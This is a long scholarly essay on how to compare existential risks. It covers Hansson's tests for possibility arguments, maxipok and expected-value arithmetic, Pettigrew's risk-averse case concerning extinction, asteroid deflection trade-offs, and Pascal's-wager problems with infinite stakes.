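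*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. Its argument would not help the both-sides objection, because if people cannot rely on indifference even for exact counterparts, they have still less reason to assume that unrelated risks are equal.

### An example with two claims

Suppose several countries plan to cool the planet for a century by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. An opponent says that if a depression or a war interrupted the spraying, the warming it had offset would return within a few years. Harvests would fail in many countries at once, and nuclear powers might fight over food. A supporter replies that cancelling the plan might start a political quarrel that ends in nuclear war. In this example, either nuclear war would end humanity.

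The supporter's claim fails the test of alternative causes. Going ahead might start a quarrel just as easily, perhaps over how much to cool the planet, and the supporter has given no reason why cancelling the plan would make one more likely. Naming the two presidents who fall out and the border where the shooting starts would not help, because somebody could tell the same story about going ahead. This is simple cluelessness, so the claim does not belong in the comparison.

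The opponent's claim passes that test. If nobody sprays, there is no hidden warming to return suddenly, so this route to war exists only if the plan goes ahead. Nuclear war could also start in other ways, but those that are equally likely under both options are background risk.

The test of alternative effects is harder for the opponent to pass. Spraying might prevent a nuclear war by sparing countries the gradual crop losses that unchecked warming would bring. This possibility has its own mechanism, and the supporter should have raised it. If it is at least as plausible as a sudden return of the warming, the opponent cannot defeat the plan just by saying that spraying could end in war.

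But both possibilities stay in the comparison. The opponent's possibility depends on how likely an interruption is and how fast the warming would return, and the supporter's depends on how badly gradual warming would damage harvests. Researchers can investigate all of these. The supporter must also count the crop losses only once. If spraying would prevent a war, that war can count as a benefit of spraying or as part of the risk of not spraying, but not as both.

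### From two tests to five steps

Hansson later made the tests part of a five-step procedure for judging mere possibility arguments about future technology:

1. Search for arguments that point in different directions.
2. Use science to make the arguments more specific or to refute them.
3. Apply the two tests.
4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are.
5. Look for a course of action that people could defend in retrospect, whatever happens.

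The search in the first step guards against two mistakes Hansson describes. People may consider only the possibilities already brought to their attention, or pick those that support what they already believe. Supporters and opponents of a plan each have a motive to search only one side, so whoever compares the risks has to search both.

Science can sometimes rule out a possibility. Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, cites researchers who conclude that the most extreme "runaway greenhouse" scenarios can be robustly ruled out. Betz also distinguishes showing that a hypothesis is false, given what people know, from showing that it is consistent with what they know. For many stories about the end of humanity, nobody has done either. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic* uses examples to show that science and argument analysis can together defeat speculative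 claims that at first seem hard to refute.

However, a possible risk does not need full scientific proof to stay in the comparison. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) defends the high standard of proof that scientists require before accepting a new claim, because it keeps scientific knowledge reliable. But he thinks it would be irrational for a decision-maker to ignore every early sign of danger that falls short of that standard.

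For the fourth step, Hansson gives three signs that a possibility is serious: novelty, a lack of limits in space or time, and interference with a complex system in balance. Chlorofluorocarbons had all three. They were new chemicals, they spread through the whole atmosphere and stayed there for decades, and the ozone layer depends on a balance between reactions that create and destroy ozone. The signs would have given people a reason to investigate before anyone had thought of ozone damage, so they partly solve a problem with principles that need a list of possible outcomes. But the signs don't measure probability, and they can appear on both sides of a comparison. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere shows all three, and adding greenhouse gases to the atmosphere largely does too.

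The last step, hypothetical retrospection, means imagining how a decision would look after events have taken one course or another. The decision is judged only on what people knew when they made it, so luck doesn't count. Hansson gives the example of a factory owner who installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building. If there is never a fire, the owner can still defend the alarm, because a fire was possible and the alarm might have saved lives. If there is a fire, the owner may regret not having bought a much more expensive sprinkler system, but can defend that choice too, since a fire was unlikely and the cost would have ruled out other investments.

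For each option, people should look for the future in which it would be hardest to defend. They should then choose an option that would be acceptable in every future or, if there is none, the option whose worst verdict is least bad. Unlike maximin, which ranks outcomes and ignores their probabilities, the imagined judge considers how likely each outcome seemed at the time. If people accept a 3% existential risk because the only alternative carries a 30% risk, their choice is easy to defend even if the catastrophe happens. Choosing the 30% risk without a very good reason would be much harder to defend.

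After an extinction, nobody would be left to look back on the decision. Hansson suggests imagining an evaluator who shares the decision-maker's moral standards for futures in which the decision-maker is no longer there to judge.

### Whether the tests bring probabilities back

The tests are for cases in which nobody can give meaningful probabilities, yet applying them requires judging whether one outcome is "not less plausible" than another. That judgment seems to be a judgment about probability.

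Hansson answers that the condition holds if the rival outcome is at least as plausible as the original, or if people cannot tell which is more plausible. People therefore don't have to restate their arguments in terms of plausibility, and he accepts that doing so might bring probabilities back "through the backdoor". The condition is meant to stop people from arguing about mere possibilities when they have better information. If there is evidence that one outcome is much more likely than the other, as there is with smoking, they have to use it.

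This works as a defence of the tests, because people can say that neither outcome seems more plausible without putting a number on either. But it also limits what the tests can show. In complex cluelessness, people cannot tell which risk is more plausible, so each possibility defeats the argument from the other. This shows only that neither possibility settles the matter alone, and one of the risks may still be ten times as large as the other. A risk can drop out of the comparison only when it is the same under both options, or when the stories about the two are exact counterparts.

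The stakes also affect which possibilities people may safely ignore. Hansson imagines checking a revolver, finding it empty and saying that he knows it is not loaded. If somebody then pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger, he would say no, citing probability or uncertainty. He considers this rational. Nobody can keep every doubt in mind, so people treat many things as settled, but they should be ready to reopen a question when more depends on the answer. When the stakes are human extinction, people should hesitate to dismiss even an unlikely danger, whichever option it counts against.

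Betz calls these symmetrical arguments "weak and preliminary", because more elaborate reasoning will make them obsolete, and suggests they may serve as a rough guide while people build better ones. Once researchers can put even approximate figures on the remaining risks, people should compare those figures.

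## Calculating which option carries less risk

If people have estimates of both the risk of acting and the risk of not acting, they should usually choose the option with the lower risk. Exceptions arise when one option would lead to a better future if humanity survives, or when the possible catastrophes are not equally bad.

The rule follows from expected value. Let p(act) be the risk of acting and p(not) the risk of not acting. Let V(act) and V(not) be the value of the future under each option if there is no existential catastrophe, averaged over the ways it might go. If an existential catastrophe has a value of zero, the expected values are:

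- **Acting:** (1 − p(act)) × V(act)
- **Not acting:** (1 − p(not)) × V(not)

When the surviving futures are equally good, V(act) and V(not) are equal and cancel out. Acting is then better exactly when p(act) is lower than p(not), however valuable the future is, as long as its value is finite and positive.

Nick Bostrom applies this reasoning to all impartial efforts to do good. His "maxipok" rule of thumb is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

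### When one surviving future is better

If the surviving futures differ in value, acting has the higher expected value only when:

p(act) < 1 − (1 − p(not)) × V(not) ÷ V(act)

Suppose that the risk of not acting is 2% and that a surviving future would be worth 5% more if people act. The limit is 1 − 0.98 ÷ 1.05, or about 6.7%. Acting could be three times as dangerous as not acting and still have the higher expected value. The limit is very sensitive to the difference in value:

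| Value of a surviving future after acting, compared with not acting | Highest acceptable risk of acting, if the risk of not acting is 2% |
|---|---|
| 50% more | 34.7% |
| 5% more | 6.7% |
| 1% more | 3.0% |
| The same | 2.0% |
| 1% less | 1.0% |
| 5% less | None |

In the last row the formula gives a negative number, so people should not act even if acting is perfectly safe.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which argues against maxipok, gives an example of this kind. Terrorists have biological weapons that could kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. But it would lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, making the whole future 5% less valuable. Maxipok favours the world government, even though that government lowers the expected value of the future from 0.99 to 0.95. The paper splits this change into a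 gain of 0.01 from the lower existential risk and a loss of 0.05 from the lower value of the surviving future.

Maxipok would still be a good guide if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to a very high value, and people could not bring about anything in between. Bostrom has suggested that many reasonably good civilisations would approach the best possible one over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that a permanent dictator could learn what is morally best and not care, or could avoid finding out. The future might then have almost any value, depending on what the dictator wanted.

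The reply seems right, but large claims about V(act) are still hard to support because they are about the whole future. A technology that makes the next fifty years much richer might make no difference to later centuries, because somebody else would have invented it by then.

### When one catastrophe is worse

Catastrophes can also differ in how much they destroy, so comparing them means multiplying the probability of each one by the loss it would cause. If the whole future is worth 100, a 1% chance of losing all of it is worse than a 5% chance of losing 10, because the expected loss is 1 rather than 0.5.

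An existential catastrophe destroys most of the future's value. If that value is 100, the loss is between 50 and 100, unless the result is worse than having no future at all. Within that range, an option with at least twice the existential risk always has the larger expected loss from existential catastrophe. When the risks are closer than that, the comparison depends on which catastrophe each option makes more likely. For example, a 4% risk of a permanent dictatorship that destroys 60% of the future's value has an expected loss of 2.4, which is less than the expected loss of 3 from a 3% risk of extinction.

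### Futures worse than extinction

A future can also be worth less than nothing, for instance if a small oligarchy enslaves everyone else for a billion years. Pettigrew's *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022) argues that, because of such futures, a person who is averse to risk may have reason not to reduce the risk of extinction. The argument uses a simple model with four futures, in which one unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy human life:

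| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | Almost 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 by giving to a charity. The other three futures become more likely in proportion to their existing probabilities, so the long happy future gains a hundred times as much probability as the long miserable one. The donation raises expected value by about a billion units.

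Pettigrew then replaces expected value with a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, who thinks that rational people may give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. The weight of each outcome is:

R(probability of an outcome at least this good) − R(probability of a better outcome)

The function R describes the person's attitude to risk. If R(x) = x, the weights are the probabilities. Pettigrew uses R(x) = x^1.5, which fits a moderately cautious person who would rather see 35 new species of bird for certain than take an even chance of seeing 100 or none.

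The exponent of 1.5 has a large effect on very small probabilities. The weight of the long happy future is (1/100,000)^1.5, or about 3 in 100 million. The weight of the long miserable future is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1.5, or about 15 in 100 million. The miserable future is a hundred times less likely than the happy one but has about five times the weight. By this measure, the donation does more harm than good, and the donor would do better to support a charity that works for a painless end to humanity.

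The long miserable future is an existential catastrophe, since it destroys all the value the future could have had. The donation makes it more likely by about one in a trillion and makes extinction less likely by one in 100,000, so it lowers the total existential risk. But for a cautious person, the miserable future matters so much more than extinction that maxipok gives the wrong answer.

Pettigrew extends the argument to people who are not cautious themselves. In one example, the leader of eight roped hikers has to decide whether to climb a dangerous stretch without consulting the others. Three of the eight would rather turn back, and a fall would injure everyone. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because people who take risks on behalf of others should give extra weight to the more cautious members of the group. A decision about extinction also affects many cautious people.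 Pettigrew doesn't recommend hastening extinction, and leaves open whether readers should reject one of the assumptions instead.

One could reject Buchak's theory because cautious choices can add up to a worse result than gambling would guarantee. In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) considers a birdwatcher who makes two choices, each between a certain 49 new species and an even chance of 100 or none. Exactly one of the two gambles will succeed, so taking both guarantees 100 species, while a cautious birdwatcher who takes the safe option both times sees 98. Pettigrew answers that a birdwatcher who knows about both choices in advance will take both gambles, even under Buchak's theory. If the second choice comes as a surprise, the loss doesn't show that the birdwatcher is irrational, because people who maximise expected value can also end up with a losing pair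 of bets when their evidence changes between the two.

The result also depends on the value assigned to the long happy future. Pettigrew finds that the donation is better after all if art, science and other achievements make that future a few times as valuable as the model assumes. For a slightly more cautious person, even eight times the value would not make the donation better.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, dispute the use of other people's attitudes to risk. They think a duty not to expose others to serious harm without their consent would more naturally explain the common intuition that the hikers' leader should turn back, though they do not claim that such a duty exists. They also show that following the attitudes of future people can make every option wrong. Suppose a couple can have a child now, who will be cautious and has an even chance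 of a very happy or a very unhappy life. Or they can wait and have a different child, who will love risk and is certain of a merely satisfactory life. Whichever child they have, that child's attitude to risk will favour the choice they did not make.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's most practical reply is that Pettigrew's donor, who fears a long miserable future, can instead work directly against permanent dictatorship and similar threats. However cautious the donor is, any given reduction in the chance of that future is better if it makes good or middling futures more likely rather than extinction. They add that the realistic ways of hastening extinction, such as war or reckless technology, could easily make a miserable future more likely too.

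This weakens the case for hastening extinction, but it isn't enough to defend maxipok, the rule of maximizing the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. If one option has a lower risk of extinction than another but a higher risk of permanent misery, a single figure for existential risk doesn't show the difference. People should estimate the two risks separately.

### Adding the background risk

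Let r be the background risk, which both options share, and suppose that it is independent of the risk that each option adds, which is the option's own risk. Humanity survives only if it escapes both, so the total for an option is:

1 − (1 − r) × (1 − own risk) = r + (1 − r) × own risk

The difference between the two totals is therefore (1 − r) times the difference between the options' own risks. If the background risk is 10% and the options' own risks are 3% and 1%, the totals are 12.7% and 10.9%. The gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.8, but the second option is still safer, as it would be with any background risk below 100%. The background risk also leaves the limit on p(act) unchanged if p(act) and p(not) stand for the options' own risks, because the factor (1 − r) multiplies both expected values and cancels out.

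Background risk affects how much reducing risk is worth. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, considers dangers that return every century. If humanity has a 20% chance of dying out in each century, it can expect about four more centuries. At 1% per century, it can expect 99. Preventing one catastrophe is worth much less at the higher risk, because another will probably follow soon.

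Thorstad applies this to an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the value of spending $250 billion to protect against biological catastrophes. They assumed the money would cut the risk by 1% of its initial level and that, without a catastrophe, Earth would have a population of 10 billion for a million years. In one of their three models, each year of life saved cost $18 to $50. With a total existential risk of 20% per century, Thorstad gets $7,100 to $20,000. If the money lowers the biological risk only in the present century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000.

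People usually cite high estimates of existential risk to argue for doing more about it, but a high risk makes each reduction less valuable unless the risk later falls. Some writers expect it to fall because they think humanity is passing through a short "time of perils", after which the risk will stay very low, but Thorstad doubts this.

The length of the future also affects the trade-off between safety and other benefits. Suppose the risk of not acting is 2%, and acting would bring a benefit worth twenty extra years of human life on Earth. If humanity can expect another four centuries, the benefit is 5% of the future's value, so the highest acceptable risk of acting is 6.7%. If humanity can expect a million years, the benefit is 0.002% of the future's value, and the highest acceptable risk is barely above 2%.

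Thorstad also objects to figures for cumulative risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a long period. If the risk in each century is p, the cumulative risk over N centuries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives, assuming the Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives over a billion years. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk in every century must be no higher than about two in a million. Many of the writers who worry most about existential risk put it at 15% to 20% for this century alone. People alive today can lower the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few, but they have little control over later ones.

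### Common errors

A comparison can easily be wrong even when every figure in it is correct. One error is to compare the total risk of one option with only the added risk of the other. In the example with totals of 12.7% and 10.9%, a supporter of the more dangerous option might say that it adds a risk of only 3%, while people face 10.9% without it. Only the second figure includes the background risk. The argument of dominant risk that Kent discusses contains the same error. An opponent can make the error in reverse by comparing the 12.7% total with the other option's added risk of 1%.

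People also forget to account for what others will do. Suppose a country could build a new weapon that carries a 3% existential risk. If the country holds back, there is a 60% chance that a rival will build a version with a 4% risk. The risk of holding back is therefore 0.6 × 0.04, or 2.4%, and a critic who puts it at zero is wrong. But supporters of the weapon should also count the rival's response to it. If the rival is certain to build its own version in reply, and the two risks are independent, the risk of building the weapon is 1 − 0.97 × 0.96, or about 6.9%.

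Comparing risks over different periods can also mislead. A one-off action with a 5% risk is fifty times as dangerous as one year at a 0.1% annual risk, but the annual risk adds up to about 9.5% over a century and about 2% over twenty years. If the action would end the annual risk, it is therefore the safer option over a century but the more dangerous one over twenty years. The calculation is harder when the annual risk changes with delay, as it may in AI development.

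The last common error is to compare only two options when there are more. Choosing between deflecting asteroids and leaving the Earth undefended is a good example, and it involves the other errors too.

### A worked case: asteroid deflection

A large asteroid could kill much of humanity, which is a reason to prepare to push one off course. Sagan and Ostro (1994) argued in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* that the preparations might be more dangerous than the asteroids, because anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push a harmless one towards it.

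By one estimate, an object large enough to disrupt civilisation hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, or a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. The existential risk is lower, because most such impacts would probably leave survivors. But if an asteroid that somebody aimed at the Earth would be about the same size, it would be equally likely to end humanity, so we can compare the two risks using only the chances of impact.

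They had no figure for the risk of misuse, but they gave reasons to worry about it. One known asteroid, 1991 OA, would pass close enough in 2070 for nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons to redirect it into the Earth. Only about one of the hundred or so large asteroids then known would offer such a chance each century. With a full catalogue of about 2,000, an attacker might be able to find and redirect one within a few years. They answered the objection that only a madman would do this by saying that madmen sometimes govern powerful states, and recalled that Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany in 1945.

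Sagan and Ostro concluded that misuse of deflection technology probably had a "much higher" annual probability than a natural impact. By their figures, comets make up as much as a quarter of the natural risk, and humanity probably lacked the means to stop those that arrive with only a few months' warning. If no comets can be stopped, deflection could remove at most three quarters of the natural risk, or about 1 in 6,700 per century. That is 1 in 670,000 per year, so any higher annual chance of misuse would make the technology a net danger.

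They proposed a third option. For $300 million, six telescopes could find more than 95% of the asteroids at least a kilometre across within 30 years. If one of them was on course for the Earth, people would probably have decades in which to build a defence, and by then the technology should be cheaper and safer. Waiting would give up almost no protection, and people would build the defence, with its danger of misuse, only in the unlikely event that astronomers found a threat.

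Astronomers have since done most of this work. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* reports that they have tracked the vast majority of asteroids, and that NASA carried out a successful deflection test in 2022. If the surveys have found 95% of the large asteroids and none of these will hit the Earth this century, only a twentieth of the asteroid risk in the 1994 estimate remains:

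| | 1994 estimate | After the surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Most that deflection could prevent, per century | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 130,000 |
| Annual chance of misuse that would cancel the benefit | 1 in 670,000 | 1 in 13 million |

The chance of misuse also looks lower than it did in 1994. Founders Pledge argues that asteroids make poor weapons because they are slow, hard to hide, likely to harm the attacker too, and usable only once. Steering an asteroid into the Earth is harder than making it miss, and defenders with the same technology could push it away again. Anyone able to do this could make biological or nuclear weapons more cheaply. If an attacker would otherwise have used one of those and done as much damage, the asteroid adds nothing to the total risk.

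These are good reasons to think misuse unlikely, but a natural impact is also very unlikely, and the surveys have lowered its estimated probability further. For deflection to reduce the total risk, the chance of misuse would have to be below about 1 in 13 million a year, and Founders Pledge calls it low without giving a number. The balance may also differ between methods. NASA's test crashed a spacecraft into its target, while nuclear explosives may be necessary only for the largest asteroids or those discovered very late. Baum (2019), in *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*, judges that nuclear deflection would tend to increase the total risk, partly through its effect on the chance of major wars, but has low confidence in this.

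If astronomers found a large asteroid on course for the Earth, the chance of a natural impact would rise from 1 in 130,000 to nearly 1, and building a defence would become the safer option even if the chance of misuse were quite high.

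## When the stakes are treated as infinite

The calculations so far assume that the value of humanity's future is finite. In *The Fate of the Earth*, Jonathan Schell (1982) argued that the stake is infinite. The risk that a nuclear war would cause extinction may be fractional, Schell wrote, but "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". Schell concluded that people must treat the possibility of extinction as if it were a certainty. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson report similar arguments about AI and about DNA research, which might produce a strain of bacteria that wipes out humanity.

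Schell meant this as an argument against nuclear weapons, but it works equally well against anything that carries any risk of extinction. Suppose that the risk of acting is 20% and the risk of not acting is 0.1%. If an existential catastrophe would destroy infinite value, the expected losses are:

- **Acting:** 0.2 × ∞ = ∞
- **Not acting:** 0.001 × ∞ = ∞

Acting is 200 times as dangerous, but the two expected losses are the same. The both-sides objection succeeds in this one setting because, once every option has some chance of catastrophe, the size of the chance makes no difference. Philosophers have studied the problem mainly through Pascal's wager.

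### Pascal's wager and the coin toss

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that a person who is unsure whether God exists should bet that he does. Betting, or "wagering for God", means taking up a way of life that fosters belief. If God exists, the reward is salvation, which Pascal thought infinitely good. In the table, p is the probability that God exists, and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are ordinary finite values:

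| | God exists (p) | God does not exist (1 − p) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ | ∞ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ | Finite |

The argument seems to work for any probability p above zero. A sceptic who gives God's existence a one in a trillion chance still gets an infinite expected value from wagering, because a trillionth of infinity is infinity.

But a mixed strategy, which leaves the choice between options to a chance event, can also have infinite expected value. Someone might toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. The expected value is then half of infinity plus half of something finite, which is infinite. Wagering only if a particular ticket wins a million-ticket lottery has the same infinite expected value. Antony Duff made this point in 1986, and Alan Hájek developed it in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003).

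Even without setting up a gamble, a person who ignores Pascal's Wager and goes for a beer might still end up wagering for God, and so might a person who practises devil worship. If these chances are above zero, both actions have infinite expected value, and so does everything else anyone could do. Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, quote Duff's conclusion that he has no reason to try to make his own belief more likely, since the expected value of his actions is already infinite. Hájek concludes more broadly that all practical reasoning would be useless. Since it plainly isn't, something must be wrong either with decision theory or with putting this kind of infinity into it.

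The same thing happens if extinction is an infinite loss. Crossing a street and staying on the kerb both carry some tiny risk of extinction, so both have an infinite expected loss.

Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, tries to save Pascal's argument without changing the arithmetic. Suppose that a person rolls a six-sided die, intending to wager for God only on a one, and rolls a four. The infinite expected value came from the chance of rolling a one, and that chance has gone, just as a lottery ticket becomes worthless after it loses. The person now has the same reason to roll again as they had to roll the first time. The chance of 25 losing rolls in a row is about 1%. Monton argues that anyone who foresees that they will almost certainly roll a one eventually might as well wager for God now.

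This is a good answer to the coin and the die, but Monton admits that it doesn't cover everything. A person could decide to wager for God in 50 years, which also has infinite expected value if there is any chance of living that long. And if people might come to believe without trying, ordinary life has infinite expected value too, so the general collapse remains. Monton's answer helps even less with extinction, because it relies on the loser being able to roll again, which nobody could do after humanity had died out.

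### Rival infinite prizes

Mixed strategies are different ways of pursuing one infinite prize. The many-gods objection is that rival options may each offer a separate infinite prize. The philosopher Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason just as Pascal did. If one possible god saves only Christians and another saves only Muslims, following either faith has infinite expected value.

Atheism still seems a worse bet than belief in a god, but Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, shows how critics make the two equal. They add a god who saves only people who do not believe in any god. An atheist only has to admit that the chance of this god existing is above zero, not believe in it. Jackson and Rogers describe a version without a god, from Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober, in which undiscovered laws of nature give atheists eternal pleasure after death and believers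 eternal pain.

Eternal punishments make the calculation worse. If each faith offers some chance of infinite reward and some chance of infinite suffering, its expected value is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Expected value then gives no way to rank the faiths, or even to call them equal.

Elster's choice about fossil fuels has the same structure as the many-gods objection, in that each option could lead to a different catastrophe. If extinction is an infinite loss, a chain of events from fuel cuts to nuclear winter, however improbable, counts as much as a well-supported model of a lethal climate.

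### Bringing the probabilities back

Few people would accept this result if they had to choose between two real gambles. Duncan imagines an urn with 999,999 black marbles and one white one, and a choice between two lottery tickets. The first wins if somebody draws a black marble, and the second wins if they draw the white one. If the prize is a million dollars, everyone should take the first ticket. If the prize is infinite happiness, the two tickets have the same expected value, but the first is still obviously better.

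George Schlesinger therefore proposed an extra rule in 1994. When two acts offer different probabilities of equally good prizes, the better act is the one with the higher probability. The rule favours wagering for God over tossing a coin. Among rival gods with equal rewards, it favours the most probable one, so the god who saves atheists matters only if it is at least as likely as the others. The rule also favours the 0.1% risk of extinction over the 20% risk.

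Hájek finds the rule plausible at first sight but notes that it is an addition to Pascal's argument. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, agrees with the rule but thinks it looks ad hoc until someone derives it from a general theory of preference. Bartha's own theory does this by replacing values with ratios.

If three outcomes are worth 10, 40 and 70, and the worst is the base-point, then the middle outcome is 30 above the base-point and the best is 60 above it. The utility of the middle outcome relative to the best is therefore 30 ÷ 60, or 0.5. This means a person would be indifferent between the middle outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst.

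Bartha defines infinite relative utility through choices as well. Salvation is infinitely better than a comfortable life if a person would give up the comfortable life for any chance of salvation, however small, even though losing the gamble would leave them with the base-point. The definition doesn't require anyone to multiply by infinity. Measured against salvation, salvation itself scores 1 and every earthly outcome scores 0. If the probability that God exists is 10%, and people can end up wagering only by the route listed, the results are:

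| Strategy | Ordinary expected value | Expected relative utility |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | 0.1 |
| Wager if a coin lands heads | ∞ | 0.05 |
| Wager if one ticket in a million wins | ∞ | 0.0000001 |
| Wager against God | Finite | 0 |

The last column gives the probability of salvation, so Schlesinger's rule follows from the theory. Bartha proves that choosing the highest figure is compatible with every standard axiom of rational preference except continuity. If a person prefers salvation to a dollar and a dollar to nothing, continuity requires some probability of salvation that is exactly as good as the dollar. For Pascal there is no such probability, because any chance above zero is better than the dollar and a zero chance is worse. Peterson's Archimedean condition is a similar requirement.

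We can apply the method to existential risk by making extinction the base-point. If survival is infinitely important, every future in which humanity survives scores 1, and an option's score is the probability that humanity survives if we choose it. Not acting scores 0.999 and acting scores 0.8, so we can compare them again.

Treating the stakes as infinite works only by ignoring nearly everything else. Suppose one policy has an existential risk of 0.1% and another 0.1000001%. The first policy scores higher even if it would keep everyone poor for ten thousand years. Ordinary benefits can decide only between options whose existential risks are exactly equal. This is maxipok without exceptions, which is much more demanding than the finite calculation.

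### Infinite numbers that behave like finite ones

Herzberg (2011), in *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager*, keeps ordinary expected values but replaces ∞ with a hyperreal number. The hyperreals include infinite numbers, which are larger than any ordinary number, and infinitesimals, which are above zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Hyperreals obey the usual rules of arithmetic, so if H is an infinite hyperreal, half of H is smaller than H, although still infinite.

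If salvation is worth H, wagering for God with a 10% chance of salvation is worth 0.1H, and tossing a coin to decide whether to wager is worth 0.05H, each give or take some finite amount. So wagering is better than tossing the coin by an infinite margin. Likewise, if extinction is a loss of H, the expected loss is 0.2H from the 20% risk and 0.001H from the 0.1% risk.

Herzberg also shows that people have a reason to maximise these values. The standard theorem that justifies maximising expected value assumes continuity, so it doesn't apply to infinite stakes. Herzberg proves a version that needs a weaker condition. In the dollar example, there must be some chance of salvation so small that the dollar is better, but that chance may be infinitesimal.

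Infinitesimal probabilities also create a loophole, as Hájek explains using a related number system. If salvation has an infinite value H and a probability of 1/H, its expected value is 1/H × H = 1, so an ordinary pleasure worth 2 is better. Someone might assign such a probability if they imagine infinitely many possible gods and see no reason to favour any of them.

Jackson and Rogers use only finite numbers. They argue that the coin toss and the rival gods expose a flaw in how people have formalized the wager, but not in the idea that infinite consequences deserve special attention. An eternity of ecstasy is clearly better than an eternity of mild contentment, though both add up to infinity. They therefore calculate each option's expected value over a fixed period and see what the ratio between those values approaches as the period gets longer.

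In Jackson and Rogers's example, a man called Peter gives atheism a probability of 50% and divides the rest among seven other worldviews. Over 100 years, atheism has the highest expected value. Over much longer periods it falls behind, because its consequences end after a century and those of some other worldviews never do. In the limit Islam comes first, although Peter gives it a probability of only 3%, partly because he assigns it a harsher hell than most of the others. Jackson and Rogers accept that the best choice depends on Peter's probabilities and on the rewards and punishments he expects, so the method does not always favor Pascal's own religion. They also admit that the method fails if the rewards fluctuate forever without any pattern, since there may then be no limit.

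This method treats existential risk less strictly than Bartha's. In the earlier case, the risk of not acting is 2% and acting would make a surviving future 5% better. Suppose also that humanity will last forever unless a catastrophe happens soon. If acting would make every later year 5% better, the number of years multiplies both expected values and cancels out, so the highest acceptable risk of acting is still about 6.7%. But if acting would improve only the next twenty years, the benefit's share of the total value shrinks towards zero as T grows, so it can't justify any extra risk.

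### Hájek's dilemma

Hájek anticipated such repairs and offered four himself. One uses infinite numbers that shrink when multiplied by a fraction. Another gives every outcome an earthly value and a heavenly value, and any difference in heavenly value outweighs any difference in earthly value. Both make wagering for God better than tossing a coin to decide, but Hájek thinks they fail as versions of Pascal's argument.

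Pascal held that adding one to infinity changes nothing, and Hájek takes this to mean that salvation is the best thing possible. If salvation is worth ∞, nothing can be better, since ∞ + 1 = ∞. But half of ∞ is also ∞, which makes the coin toss as good as the wager. If salvation is instead worth an infinite number such as H, half of H is less than H, but H + 1 is more than H. H² is larger than H by a factor of H, so salvation would be far from the best thing possible. The scale of earthly and heavenly values has the same problem, because one could add a third kind of value that outweighs both.

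Bartha replies that relative utilities avoid the dilemma because they never give salvation a value that a larger number could exceed. Herzberg constructs a set of numbers in which adding to the largest member leaves it unchanged but multiplying it by a fraction shrinks it. Hájek had seen no prospect of finding such a set. However, Herzberg's proof that rational preferences can fit these numbers needs restrictive assumptions, including indifference among all outcomes other than salvation. Jackson and Rogers give up the claim that salvation is the best thing possible. They find it much less plausible than the claim that a 90% chance of an infinite good is better than a 10% chance.

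Jackson and Rogers's reply is enough for existential risk. We can compare two policies without believing that humanity's future is the best thing imaginable, so it is no objection to the comparison that something more valuable is conceivable.

The dilemma leaves a practical question about whether one infinite future can be better than another, and by how much. Bartha imagines two gods who both offer endless life. At every moment of that life, Argle gives a finite amount of happiness and Bargle gives an infinite amount. Bartha would choose whichever god is more likely to exist, because an infinitely good prize isn't worth risking for an even better one. Bartha presents this as prudent advice that people may reject. But if Argle's prize is worth an infinite amount H and Bargle's is worth H², even a one in a trillion chance of Bargle's is better than the certainty of Argle's.

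The same disagreement arises in the example of a permanent 5% improvement. Bartha's advice is to accept no additional existential risk to get it, while Jackson and Rogers's method allows the risk to rise from 2% to almost 6.7%. If somebody claimed that a new technology might lead to a future whose value is a higher order of infinity, hyperreal values could justify almost any risk of extinction for a tiny chance of reaching it.

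### Very large but finite stakes

None of these repairs is needed if the stakes are finite. However large they are, a 20% risk has 200 times the expected loss of a 0.1% risk. Hájek notes the irony that a large enough finite reward would make wagering for God the only rational choice, but Pascal's reward of ∞ does not.

There are good reasons to treat the stakes as finite. If humanity must die out when the universe can no longer support life, its future contains a limited number of lives. Hájek and Jackson report that some decision theorists also think there must be a limit on how good or bad any outcome can be, though others defend unlimited values. But anyone who gives an endless future even a small probability, and values it at ∞, still gets an infinite expected value. They need one of the repairs or an argument that value has a limit.

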